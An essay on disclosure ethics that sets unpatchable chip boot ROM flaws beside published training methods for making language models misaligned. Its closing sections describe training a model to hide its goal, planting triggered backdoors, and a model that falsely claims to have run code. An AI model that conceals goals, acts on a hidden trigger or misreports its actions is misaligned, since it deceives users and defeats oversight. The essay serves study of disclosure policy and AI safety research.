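# Disclosure Without a Fix: Unpatchable Hardware Flaws and Methods for Making AI Models Misaligned

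## How disclosure norms came to assume a fix

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a computer product's maker, its users, or the public about a security flaw in the product. Researchers, companies and governments have developed norms for disclosure over some thirty years, and most of those norms assume that somebody can fix the flaw.

Sometimes nobody can fix a flaw. In June 2026 the European security firm Paradigm Shift published a working attack on the first code that runs inside Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The factory writes that code into the silicon, so Apple cannot correct it with an update, and the flaw lasts as long as the phone (The Hacker News, *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain*, 2026). An attacker needs the phone in hand, which reduces the danger considerably, but there are millions of such phones, according to SecurityWeek's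 *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*.

The other case comes from research on artificial intelligence. In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a language model, a program that writes text, to pursue a goal and conceal it when asked, so that teams of investigators could practise finding it. The paper describes the training, and no company can send out an update that makes such training stop working everywhere. Both cases raise the question of what can justify making a danger public when no fix will follow.

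A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a product do something its owner or maker did not allow. An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is an update from the maker that removes the vulnerability from products already in use. A mitigation makes an attack less likely or less harmful but leaves the flaw in place.

The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs. It sits in read-only memory that the manufacturer permanently sets when making the chip, so a firmware update cannot patch it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled security reports since 1988, made this point in its note on checkm8, a boot ROM flaw in older iPhones. Fusée Gelée, a boot ROM flaw in the Nvidia chip of early Nintendo Switch consoles, cannot be patched by a firmware update either.

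### Three policies and their deadlines

*Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a guideline from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the usual names for the three options open to someone who finds a vulnerability. Full disclosure means publishing all details to everyone at once. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and the public later, usually after a patch or a deadline. Non-disclosure, as NCSC uses the term, means selling the vulnerability or using it oneself, though a finder can also withhold it by telling nobody. NCSC prefers coordination. So does CERT/CC, whose *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research finding that society does badly whether finders tell everyone everything or keep it all secret.

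Secrecy seems to have come before public disclosure. *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a flyingpenguin blog post with corrections from people who remember the period, includes the recollection that people traded flaws in secret for a long time before CERT/CC existed. The Bugtraq mailing list opened in 1993, partly because its users thought CERT/CC was doing the job poorly, and it made reporting a flaw to everyone easy. According to a chronology at the University of Fribourg, the first attempt at formal rules between finder and maker was the RFPolicy of June 2000, by a hacker who called himself Rain Forest Puppy. His plan already included a fix, since he wanted the two sides to cooperate towards a joint announcement that included the maker's patch. The finder could decide how much technical detail to add.

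In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish the vulnerabilities it received 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The rule drew immediate criticism. Government Technology reported that Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that attackers did not need 45 days, though he also said CERT/CC could hardly please both camps. Much of the industry at the time spoke of "responsible" disclosure. The term "coordinated" gained ground in July 2010 with Microsoft's blog post *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. NCSC later explained the change by saying that "responsible" put too much of the burden on the person reporting the flaw, when finder and maker ought to be equal partners.

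Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, did most to make the fixed deadline normal. Its researchers had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade before the team existed. Many fixes took more than six months and some never arrived (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team calls that older arrangement "coordinated disclosure" to distinguish it from its own, but both are coordinated under the definition above, since the maker hears first. From 2021 Project Zero gave makers 90 days to produce a patch and, if they met the deadline, withheld the details for another 30 days so that users could install it. In July 2025 it added an early notice that would name the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of a report, but not give the technical details (Willis, 2025).

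Most of these provisions ended in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish a set number of days after its report, whether or not the maker had fixed anything. The new rule removed the extra 30 days and the short grace period for makers who had nearly finished a fix. Three days later, Anthropic, which now uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software, shortened its own window in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps its 45-day window. The table gives the rules as of December 2026.

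| Organisation | Time from report to publication | Flaws that are hard or impossible to fix |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Later publication where the fix needs a change to a standard or to core parts of an operating system |
| Silvanovich (Project Zero) | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Rare exceptions, as for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | Anthropic agrees a timetable with the maker |
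| NCSC | About 60 days for software, six months for hardware | The organisation may accept the risk and leave the flaw |

### The standard argument for publishing

The policies differ in their numbers but rest on much the same reasoning, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A fix is possible.
2. The maker will produce it if someone reports the flaw or applies pressure.
3. Users will install it.
4. Attackers may find the flaw anyway.
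5. So a short period of secrecy followed by publication lowers total harm.

Hardly anyone argues that a fix is possible, because for software one nearly always is. The NCSC calls the disclosure of knowledge after remediation the cornerstone of the whole process.

There is decent evidence that makers respond to the pressure of a deadline. By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch, so makers had met the deadline (with its extensions) in 95.5 per cent of cases. One company became 40 per cent faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures about reports from an unusually prominent team, and a lone researcher may get less attention.

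Users are less dependable about installing fixes. Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware in March 2017, and two months later the ransomware still spread to some 230,000 computers in a day. Part of the delay is outside users' control. Willis pointed out that a chip company may finish a fix long before the phone makers that buy its chips include it in their own updates. Publishing a flaw helps because people who run computers often put off patching until they have a reason to do it. In *Public Awareness*, CERT/CC therefore warns makers against fixing flaws silently.

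Attackers sometimes find the same flaw on their own, which is called independent discovery, and the best-known older estimate of how often this happens is low. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of secret vulnerabilities in 2017 and estimated that outsiders had discovered about 5.7 per cent of them after a year. That figure probably understates the present rate. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and she expects attackers with language models to do the same. Anthropic has also seen more rediscovery as models improve, although neither organisation has quantified the trend. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its British,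 Dutch and Japanese counterparts draw the practical lesson that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk.

If no fix is possible, the period of secrecy loses its main purpose, which was to give the maker time to write a patch. Publication also loses its main benefits, because pressure cannot produce a patch and users have nothing to install. The only remaining premise is that some attackers might find the flaw independently, which does not by itself justify revealing it to all of them. A well-funded intelligence service may have a fair chance of discovering a boot ROM flaw within a few years, but a thief with a stolen phone has almost none until somebody publishes the exploit.

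In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș examined records from 11 million computers and found that the number of attacks using a secretly exploited flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after the flaw became public.

Project Zero holds that publishing a few unfixed vulnerabilities makes no real difference to what attackers can do in the short term. Its reports usually cover one flaw in a chain that an attacker would need, and anyone able to build the rest of the chain could find a substitute. A patch also usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, so the exposure is brief.

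I doubt that much of this transfers.

The exposure is brief only when a patch follows, and a boot ROM flaw cannot be patched. Paradigm Shift published a working exploit for the chip's start-up code, which leaves an attacker far less to add than a typical Project Zero report does. Project Zero's comparison is also with publication after a patch, so it is little help in judging how publication compares with silence. Even for ordinary software, Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages, after software makers warned that an abrupt cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while the makers were still speeding up their repairs.

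Publication might still help people who can replace a device, guard it more closely or stop keeping secrets on it. But that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made a similar point in 2020, arguing that AI researchers cannot assume publication favours defenders as it often does for software flaws.

### What current guidance says when no fix is coming

Advice for someone who finds a flaw that can't be fixed is fairly consistent on the early steps. The finder should still tell the maker, and bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the maker will not engage. Advice on publication is less settled, largely because it tends to be written for cases where a fix is late or the maker refuses.

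According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, once a maker has reviewed a report and declined to act, the finder has no further implied obligation to the process and may publish alone or turn to a coordinator. Project Zero's earlier rule was to publish the details of a flaw whether the maker "cannot" or "will not" fix it. This makes sense as a way to discourage lazy refusals, but it has no such effect on a maker that wants to repair a chip and can't.

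CERT/CC's defence of its 45-day rule has a similar gap. Asked whether silence would be better when no fix exists, it answers that without a responsible channel, people who find flaws will often publish them, exploits included, to force makers to act. Elsewhere CERT/CC concedes that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give the adversary an advantage while the problem remains unfixed, and a boot ROM flaw remains unfixed for the life of the device.

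CERT/CC's guidance on public awareness comes closest to a rule for flaws that can't be fixed. It generally favors disclosure, but where an attack could endanger lives or do severe social and economic damage, it allows a finder to hold the report indefinitely, until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems. Evidence of attacks, or evidence that an adversary knows about the flaw, reopens the decision. For a chip, this could mean years of silence, with no reliable way to tell whether an attacker has already found the flaw.

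Mitigation gets less attention than one might expect. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* recommends it, but says it should "at best be treated as a temporary solution". In the boot ROM case, mitigation is the only option short of a new device. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* does recognise that some embedded products may need physical replacement. Silvanovich urges all makers to plan responses other than a patch, since defenders may not be the first to find a bug. Project Zero will continue to grant occasional deadline exceptions for hardware, as it did when it gave Spectre and Meltdown 216 days.

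NCSC gives the frankest advice, which is that if a flaw is impossible or very costly to resolve, the organisation responsible may treat it as an accepted risk, possibly after consulting the finder. That works well enough when the organisation runs the vulnerable system itself, but a chip maker accepts the risk on behalf of its customers, who may not know about it. The 2026 guide from CISA and its partners has no separate advice on such flaws.

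CERT/CC says the point of disclosure is to provoke some action, and that a report with too little detail to do so has failed. This idea is useful whether or not a patch exists. Someone who finds an unfixable flaw therefore has to ask what anyone who learned of it could do, and how much detail they would need.

### Language models and deliberate misalignment

An AI language model takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. By repeating this, it writes answers, essays or computer code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training rather than by hand. In training, a computer runs the model on a vast quantity of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions.

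Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that uses selected examples or scores for good and bad answers. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The same technique can also train a model to behave badly. Some developers release their models' weights, which lets anyone with the skill and modest computing power fine-tune a copy.

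A backdoor is trained behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a model might answer questions normally until a request contains a certain phrase, and then start giving sabotaged answers. Ordinary testing will probably miss this, because testers do not know the phrase.

A misalignment method is a training procedure that gives a model hidden or harmful goals, whether or not it uses a trigger. Researchers use such methods to make model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given a bad trait so that researchers can study it. The name comes from biology, where a scientist may breed mice with a disease to learn how it develops and what treats it. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to conceal its goal is a model organism. The researchers could have announced only that such a model was possible, released the model, or explained how to train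 another, and each choice would have enabled readers to do quite different things.

A misalignment method does not fit the definition of a vulnerability well. Someone who fine-tunes their own copy of a model is effectively its owner, and the training works as designed. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can mitigate the problem by screening its customers' data, but it has no control over copies on other people's machines.

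## Boot ROM flaws that no update can repair

A boot ROM flaw clearly meets the definition of a vulnerability, because it lets someone run code that the device's maker did not approve. The way a device starts helps explain why the flaw cannot be patched and how much danger remains.

### How a device starts

When someone switches on a phone or a games console, the processor first runs the boot ROM, a small program built into the chip. The boot ROM loads a larger program, called a bootloader, from storage. The bootloader usually loads another, and the last one loads the operating system.

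Makers use this sequence to control what a device will run. They give each program a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a device can check without the key. If anyone alters the program, the signature no longer matches. The boot ROM checks the first bootloader before running it, that bootloader checks the next program, and so on up to the operating system. The security company Kaspersky calls this a chain of trust.

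The boot ROM runs first, so no earlier code checks it. An attacker who takes control at this point can skip the first check and load a different bootloader, which need not check anything that follows. Even error-free later checks give no protection if the attacker decides whether they run.

Timing makes this worse, because a chip starts with everything open and locks away its most sensitive contents as start-up proceeds. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, her 2018 report to Nvidia on the flaw she named Fusée Gelée, the security researcher Kate Temkin explained that an attacker gets in before those contents are locked and can read secret keys stored in the chip.

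Attackers cannot rewrite the boot ROM either, so they have to attack it through data it reads, usually in recovery mode. In this mode, the boot ROM accepts software over a USB cable, so a device can be restored even if damaged storage prevents it from starting normally. Manufacturers and service centres use Qualcomm's version, Emergency Download Mode, to repair phones that won't start. Apple's version is called DFU (Device Firmware Upgrade) mode. Recovery code has to be in the boot ROM because everything else may be broken, and it has to handle data from an unknown computer before any other protection is running. All the boot ROM flaws described below can be exploited through a recovery mode.

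Temkin also found that Nvidia's boot ROM had none of the usual protections that make a programming error harder to exploit. She thought this was partly due to a lack of space.

### What read-only memory rules out

The factory builds the boot ROM into the chip, so an update cannot overwrite it. On Nvidia's chips, the factory can make a few small corrections to the boot ROM during manufacture by burning fuses, microscopic links that a chip can break once and never restore. When the device is ready for sale, burning another fuse blocks access to the fuses that hold corrections. Temkin therefore proposed no solution for devices that customers already owned.

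Manufacturers have a security reason to make the boot ROM unchangeable. In an FAQ that Kotaku Australia reported, Temkin argued that if the maker could change it after sale, anyone with a powerful enough exploit could change it too, and their changes would permanently bypass start-up security.

Whether a flaw can be repaired depends on where it sits, and a repairable flaw can be just as severe as an unrepairable one. The researcher Triszka Balázs found a flaw called Selfblow in a bootloader for Nvidia's Tegra chips and said that it completely defeated secure boot, the name for this whole system of checks. He believed it affected every Tegra device then released except the Switch, which uses a different bootloader. But a bootloader sits in storage that an update can rewrite, and Nvidia issued an update, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit*.

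When the flaw is in the boot ROM, the maker can still fix it in chips it has not yet produced. Recalling products already sold would mean replacing the main chip or the whole device for every customer, and neither Nintendo nor Apple did this in the cases below. Owners can keep strangers away from the device. Sometimes the maker can also make an attack harder by closing the route to the flaw or by protecting valuable data separately.

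### Fusée Gelée

Temkin belonged to ReSwitched, a group that worked to let Nintendo Switch owners run their own software on the console. The Switch uses Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. She found a coding mistake in the chip's boot ROM that made it answer certain requests with as much data as the connected computer asked for, even when the actual answer was shorter. The extra data overwrote memory that controls what the chip does next. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the official US record, lists the flaw as a buffer overflow in some Tegra processors released before 2016.

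Temkin believed that the flaw affected every Tegra chip before the Tegra X2. That would include the chips in every Switch sold by then. Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* also lists Nvidia's Shield devices and Google's Pixel C tablet. Temkin wrote that the flaw's breadth "significantly complicated the ethics involved", as quoted in Softpedia's *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip* (2018).

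She told Nvidia first. Other companies that use Tegra chips in their products, including Nintendo, also received the report, she told The Register (*I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018). In her report, she said she would publish on 15 June 2018 or as soon as another group released a working version, whichever came first.

The second condition took effect almost two months early, because others had found the flaw too. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a list that Switch hackers maintain, dates the discovery to January 2018 and the publication to 23 April. It credits the discovery to the group fail0verflow and a hacker called shuffle2, then lists four other people or teams who found the flaw independently, including Temkin's, and adds "many others". According to Kotaku Australia, fail0verflow had told Google almost three months earlier, because Tegra devices often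 run Google's Android, and had planned to go public on 25 April. In the same week, a member of another hacking team briefly described the bug, and fail0verflow brought its own release forward.

A competing group, Team Xecuter, had announced that it would sell a modification for the Switch based on this flaw or a very similar one.

In the report to Nvidia, Temkin argued that other groups already appeared to have the exploit, one of them with plans to sell it. She said prompt disclosure would narrow the gap between what those groups and the public knew, so that people could judge their own risk and move to other devices where possible. She released the full exploit after another group's disclosure, and explained in an email to The Register that a leak changes the timetable when nobody can patch the flaw. Malicious people can develop even a sketchy underground release, she wrote, so she preferred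 the public to have the details and know how to defend itself.

The claim about other finders is very well supported. At least five people or teams found the same flaw within months, a far higher rate than RAND's estimate of 5.7 per cent a year for secret software vulnerabilities. But we can't expect the same of every boot ROM flaw, because these people were all studying one popular console. The bug was also easy to find, according to fail0verflow, who wrote in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that it was so obvious that someone would inevitably release it.

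The claim about defence is weaker, at least for owners of the console. Every Switch in the shops had the flaw, so nobody could exchange an old one for a safe one. Most owners also had little to fear from an attack that requires someone to hold their console and restart it. Nintendo and the companies that sell Switch games were more likely to be harmed. fail0verflow acknowledged this risk when it wrote that past releases had made it wary of helping piracy.

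The warning was more useful to makers of other products. In June 2018 the network equipment company Cisco (2018) announced that it had identified all its products with the Tegra X1 and had released software updates that permanently disable their recovery mode. The faulty code is still in the chip, but an attacker can no longer reach it by the published route. Cisco dated the disclosure to the public release in April. The case shows that a company that knows about an unpatchable flaw can sometimes do something about it, but not that Cisco needed the public release, since Nvidia could have passed it the same report in private.

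None of this required releasing a working exploit to everyone. An owner deciding whether to replace a device needs to know that the flaw exists, which chips have it and that an attacker must have physical access. Temkin's reasons support publishing those facts soon. They give less support to releasing the code, apart from the fact that competing code was already out. Her project Atmosphère, a custom version of the Switch's system software that owners could install using the flaw, also stood to benefit. That is no reason to doubt her sincerity, but the release was clearly meant partly for hobbyists.

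Hobbyists did use the flaw. Along with its exploit, fail0verflow published a way to run Linux on the Switch. Some later uses were repairs. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (Lu, 2022) describes reviving a dead Nvidia television box that accepted recovery software only if Nvidia had signed it, so in practice only Nvidia's factories could repair it. Lu drew on earlier work that had adapted ReSwitched's tool to get around this restriction on older Tegra devices. Because the flaw cannot be patched, Nvidia cannot block such repairs with an update.

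### checkm8

On 27 September 2019, an iPhone researcher known as axi0mX announced a "permanent unpatchable bootrom exploit" on Twitter and posted the code on GitHub for anyone to download. The exploit, called checkm8, worked on iPhones from the 4S to the X, along with many iPads, several Apple Watches and other products with chips of the same generations. Apple had released no fix for the affected devices beforehand, though its A12 and later chips did not have the flaw.

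Advance notice might still have given Apple time to strengthen the software that runs after start-up, or to warn the people most at risk.

*New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019) summarizes an interview with axi0mX that presented checkm8 as a gain for researchers, hobbyists and hackers, who had not had such deep access to Apple's devices in almost a decade. Pressure on Apple had little to do with the release. Apple restricts what even the owner of an iPhone can see or change, and removing those restrictions is called jailbreaking. Thomas Reed of the security company Malwarebytes, who took part in the interview, explained in *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (Malwarebytes, 2019) that research on Apple's phone software is close to impossible on a device with its restrictions in place. With checkm8, researchers could examine any version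 of that software that runs on the older phones, find other flaws, and report them to Apple for repair.

A researcher needs the exploit code itself to study a phone, while a Switch owner weighing up a risk needed only to know that an exploit existed.

checkm8 also had limits that made it less useful to a thief than the headlines suggested.

- An attacker has to have the phone, connect it to a computer and put it into DFU mode. No combination with other exploits makes the attack work remotely.
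- The effect ends when the phone restarts, so the attacker has to run the exploit again at every start.
- The Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's encryption keys, keeps working. Someone who finds or steals a phone and does not know its passcode is therefore unlikely to get at the encrypted data.

checkm8 was not a complete jailbreak either. A person with no experience would still have found it very hard to do anything useful with it. Reed had an iPhone X, which was on the list, and said he would keep it until he had a better reason to upgrade.

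Security researchers were the expected users of the flaw, followed by police forensic firms, which sell equipment and software for extracting evidence from phones. Reed noted that these firms might already have known about the flaw in secret, and that the access it gave them could serve unlawful surveillance as well as help investigations. One of these firms, Elcomsoft, was still developing its checkm8 tools almost seven years later. In April 2026, Afonin (2026) announced in *Low-Level Extraction for iOS 17 and 18* that the company had extended them to Apple's latest updates for the old devices.

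There is much less evidence about criminals' use of checkm8. Reed knew of no attacks when it came out and thought the public might never hear of any. He also said Apple's restrictions make it hard to tell whether anyone has tampered with a phone, so a lack of reported victims is weaker evidence that no attacks happened than it would be for an ordinary computer.

### The Tegra X2

Temkin had cited the Tegra X2 as the chip unaffected by Fusée Gelée, and she hoped Nvidia's next chip would be unaffected too. In December 2025, Elise Amber Katze showed that the X2 had its own boot ROM flaw.

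Katze (2025) started with the Magic Leap One, Magic Leap's first augmented-reality headset. The company had switched off the servers needed to activate it, which left working hardware useless. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, she said she morally disliked companies turning functional devices into waste to sell newer ones. She first found two flaws in the headset's bootloader, one of which allowed a change to survive a restart. She then extracted a copy of the boot ROM from a development kit and found an error in its USB recovery mode that affects every Tegra X2.

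Katze also demonstrated the attack on versions 2 and 2.5 of the hardware that runs Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance, which uses the same chips as the discarded headsets. An attacker still needs access to the device's USB connection. Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Nvidia no longer makes the chip, which dates from 2016. The article's headline refers to millions of devices at risk, but it would be safer to say that millions may contain the flaw, because the risk depends on where each device is and who can plug something into it.

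Katze justifies the work by appealing to ownership. Her argument is strong for the owner of an abandoned headset, who can use it again. It does not obviously apply to the owner of a car with the same chip, who gains nothing from the discovery and may not know the chip is there.

### Two disclosures in 2026

Kaspersky told Qualcomm about a boot ROM flaw in its chips in March 2025. Qualcomm acknowledged the flaw the following month, and Kaspersky disclosed it publicly in April 2026. The public therefore waited about thirteen months, more than twice the six months that the Dutch NCSC suggests for hardware. Kaspersky (2026) warns that an attacker could access any data on the device, as well as its camera and microphone, and that other Qualcomm chips may have the same flaw.

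The public notice, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), names seven series of chips, the general type of error and the possible damage, but contains no exploit. Kaspersky rates the attack as complex and says it requires physical access. The company had little to offer owners beyond advice to strictly control who can touch the device and to watch for odd behaviour, such as the device heating up when nobody is using it. Controlling access works if the owner can manage it. Watching for odd behaviour is a poor substitute for a repair, since a careful attacker need not make anything heat up.

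The usbliter8 attack on Apple's A12 and A13 chips, disclosed in June, exploits a hardware fault in a USB controller that Apple buys from Synopsys. The fault is exploitable because Apple's start-up code on those chips leaves a memory protection switched off. The chip one generation older is not vulnerable because its software happens to clear the error each time, and chips from the A14 onwards appear to have the protection switched on. The flaw affects iPhones from the XS to the 11 series, several iPads and Apple Watches, and the HomePod mini speaker.

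Paradigm Shift coordinated with Apple before publishing the full technical account and working code together. The firm said in *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) that it wanted to document the real effect of such flaws, add to the understanding of boot ROM security, and show that even recent chips can fail through subtle hardware errors. It advised owners to move to newer hardware. The Secure Enclave remained intact, but the firm warned that control of the boot ROM might open new ways to attack it.

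On 19 June The Hacker News reported that nobody had publicly documented an attack using the flaw, but within three weeks claims in a lawsuit suggested otherwise.

Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police and governments, sued Paradigm Shift and a former engineer on 7 July. It alleges that usbliter8 is essentially a secret capability the engineer worked on for Magnet in 2023 and 2024 (9to5Mac, *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade secrets*, 2026). No court has established this. If Magnet is right about its own products, its customers had been using the flaw to open iPhones before it became public, according to Сизов's *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone* (2026). He adds that both companies develop such tools for government clients.

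Magnet's complaint contains evidence in favour of disclosure. Magnet told the court that publication had alerted Apple, given it a chance to fix the flaw, and so made the capability worth less to customers. Apple cannot fix the boot ROM, but it can make the rest of the phone harder to search once an attacker is in, and Magnet, which earned money from the secret, evidently took that possibility seriously. Magnet is seeking compensation, so it has reason to exaggerate the loss, but the holder of a secret exploit rarely tells a court that publicity helps the phone's maker.

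Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a judge ordered the exploit taken offline in July and that Paradigm Shift's post came down. By then the code had been public for about a month. Elcomsoft had already described its work with the exploit on 15 July in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026). It later released usbliter8 tools for two Apple Watch models and an Apple TV, and added the HomePod mini on 9 October. The order may have made the exploit harder for newcomers to find, but the order did not remove the code from the people who already had it.

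### Degrees of "unpatchable"

All five flaws are unpatchable in the strict sense that nobody can remove them from a chip that has left the factory, but their consequences for the chip's owner differ greatly.

| Flaw | Made public | Newer chips | Limits on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusée Gelée | April 2018 | Tegra X2 did not have it, but every Switch then on sale did | Physical access; Cisco disabled recovery mode on its own products |
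| checkm8 | September 2019 | Apple's A12 and later do not have it | Physical access; ends at restart; Secure Enclave intact |
| Tegra X2 | December 2025 | Nvidia corrected later versions | Physical access |
| Qualcomm | April 2026 | Kaspersky warns that more chips may have it | Physical access; complex attack |
| usbliter8 | June 2026 | Apple's A14 and later appear safe | Physical access; Secure Enclave not broken |

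It is useful to distinguish three conditions that a device with a permanent flaw can be in.

- The flaw is *closed off* if an update has blocked the known route to it. Cisco's products are the example.
- It is *contained* if attackers can reach it but another part of the device still protects what matters most, as the Secure Enclave does on a locked iPhone.
- It is *exposed* if attackers can reach it and only physical control of the device stands in the way. Every Switch on sale in April 2018 was in this position.

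These conditions can change while the chip stays the same. A new attack on the Secure Enclave would expose a flaw that had been contained, and an update might close off a flaw that had seemed hopeless. When checkm8 came out, a commenter on Schneier's blog wrote that if Apple could make the attack so awkward that someone had to take the chip out of the phone, that would be practically as good as a fix. Cisco had done something similar a year earlier. Its update was a mitigation rather than a patch, since the faulty code is still there, but a customer would have trouble telling the difference.

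Makers do not always close off a flaw, probably in part because doing so can mean removing recovery mode, which exists to rescue broken devices. Without it, a broken device may be impossible to restore.

The other difference is how many devices have the flaw and whether that number is rising or falling. A patch can reach millions of devices in a few weeks, but a boot ROM flaw goes away only as devices are replaced, and the number of affected devices starts to fall only after the manufacturer stops making more. Nintendo was still selling Switches with the Fusée Gelée flaw when Temkin published, so the number of vulnerable consoles kept rising until a revised chip arrived. Apple's newest iPhones were already free of the checkm8 flaw in September 2019, but its seventh-generation iPad, introduced that month, still had it. Production of the Tegra X2 had ended before Katze gave her talk.

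Once production stops, delaying publication of a flaw reduces exposure because owners gradually retire the affected devices. If *N* devices are in use and owners retire a fixed share *r* of them each year, *N*(1 − *r*)^*t* remain after *t* years. If *r* is one fifth, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 21 per cent of the devices are still in use after seven years. Adding up the devices in use at the start of each year gives a total exposure of *N*/*r* device-years, or five years for each original device. Delaying publication by one year avoids a fifth of that total, and delaying it by two years avoids 36 per cent.

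Delaying publication helps gradually, as vulnerable devices go out of use, but there is no particular day when publishing becomes safe, as there roughly is when a patch arrives for ordinary software. Any estimate of when the benefits of publishing equal the harms therefore depends heavily on how quickly those devices disappear.

The real rate is unlikely to be constant. Phones pass to second owners, and hardware inside a car may last as long as the car. The phones affected by usbliter8 were up to eight years old when it appeared. They could still run Apple's current software (TechSpot, *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips still running Apple's latest iOS*, 2026). A phone in a police evidence store has left normal use but is still worth attacking, which may help explain why Elcomsoft keeps its checkm8 tools up to date. Exploits can also slow the decline a little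 by bringing devices back into service, as happened with Lu's television box and Katze's headset.

Owners can fully remove a boot ROM flaw only by replacing the device, as with the master-keyed locks whose weakness Matt Blaze published in 2003, but replacement protects them only from the flaw that people know about. In 2019 Malwarebytes correctly told readers that the iPhone XS, XR and 11 were safe from checkm8, but usbliter8 affects those same phones. The Tegra X2 similarly escaped Fusée Gelée but turned out to have a different error in the same part of the boot ROM. In each case, owners of the newer chip had around seven years before anyone published an attack on it, though some iPhone owners had rather less time if Magnet's account is correct.

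## Training methods that give a model hidden or harmful goals

A boot ROM never changes after the chip leaves the factory, but anyone who holds a language model's weights can change them. This makes a bad trait easier to remove from a model than a flaw from a chip, but also easier to add.

### How training plants a trait

In fine-tuning, a developer collects example requests, *x*, and the answers, *y*, that the model should give to them. A computer then adjusts the model's weights, *θ*, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

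*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and the sum runs over all the examples. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answers are good for anyone, so examples of sabotage teach sabotage in the same way that examples of polite refusal teach refusal. Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety measures. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he says he sees "no real fundamental difference" between fine-tuning a model to be helpful and honest and fine-tuning it to reason deceptively.

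The formula also doesn't specify why a model gives the right answers. Hubinger compares training to a job interview. An applicant who says they love the company may mean it or may just want the salary, and the interviewer hears the same words either way. Training likewise ensures that a model does well on the examples, but not that it will do well in situations they don't cover. Someone who plants a backdoor exploits this deliberately by supplying examples of one behaviour with the trigger and another without it.

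Researchers have trained traits into models using conversations that show the behaviour, and using documents that only describe an assistant behaving that way. In some experiments, training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer gave it a much broader bad trait.

### A defect, a trained model and a method

"Misaligned" can refer to a fault in a product, a model that someone has deliberately corrupted, or the knowledge of how to corrupt one. The distinction matters because different people would have to fix each problem.

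*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, responds to certain prompts by claiming to have run code when it has no means of running any. This is an ordinary defect. Nobody is known to have planted it, and Alibaba can try to train it out of the next version, as a software company would fix a bug.

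Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal its goal. That model is a file of weights, and anyone who receives a copy gets the bad trait too, without needing to know how to train a model. Anyone who holds a copy can also delete it, and if nobody shares the file, the trait doesn't spread.

A misalignment method is a description of how to make such files. A reader can apply it to models from several makers, possibly including models built after it was published. Deleting one misaligned model has no effect on the method.

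No company can send out a patch against a misalignment method, because the method depends on the model's capacity to learn from examples. Fine-tuning depends on the same capacity, so a maker that removed it would also remove fine-tuning. A boot ROM exploit, by contrast, takes advantage of a mistake that the maker can avoid in later chips.

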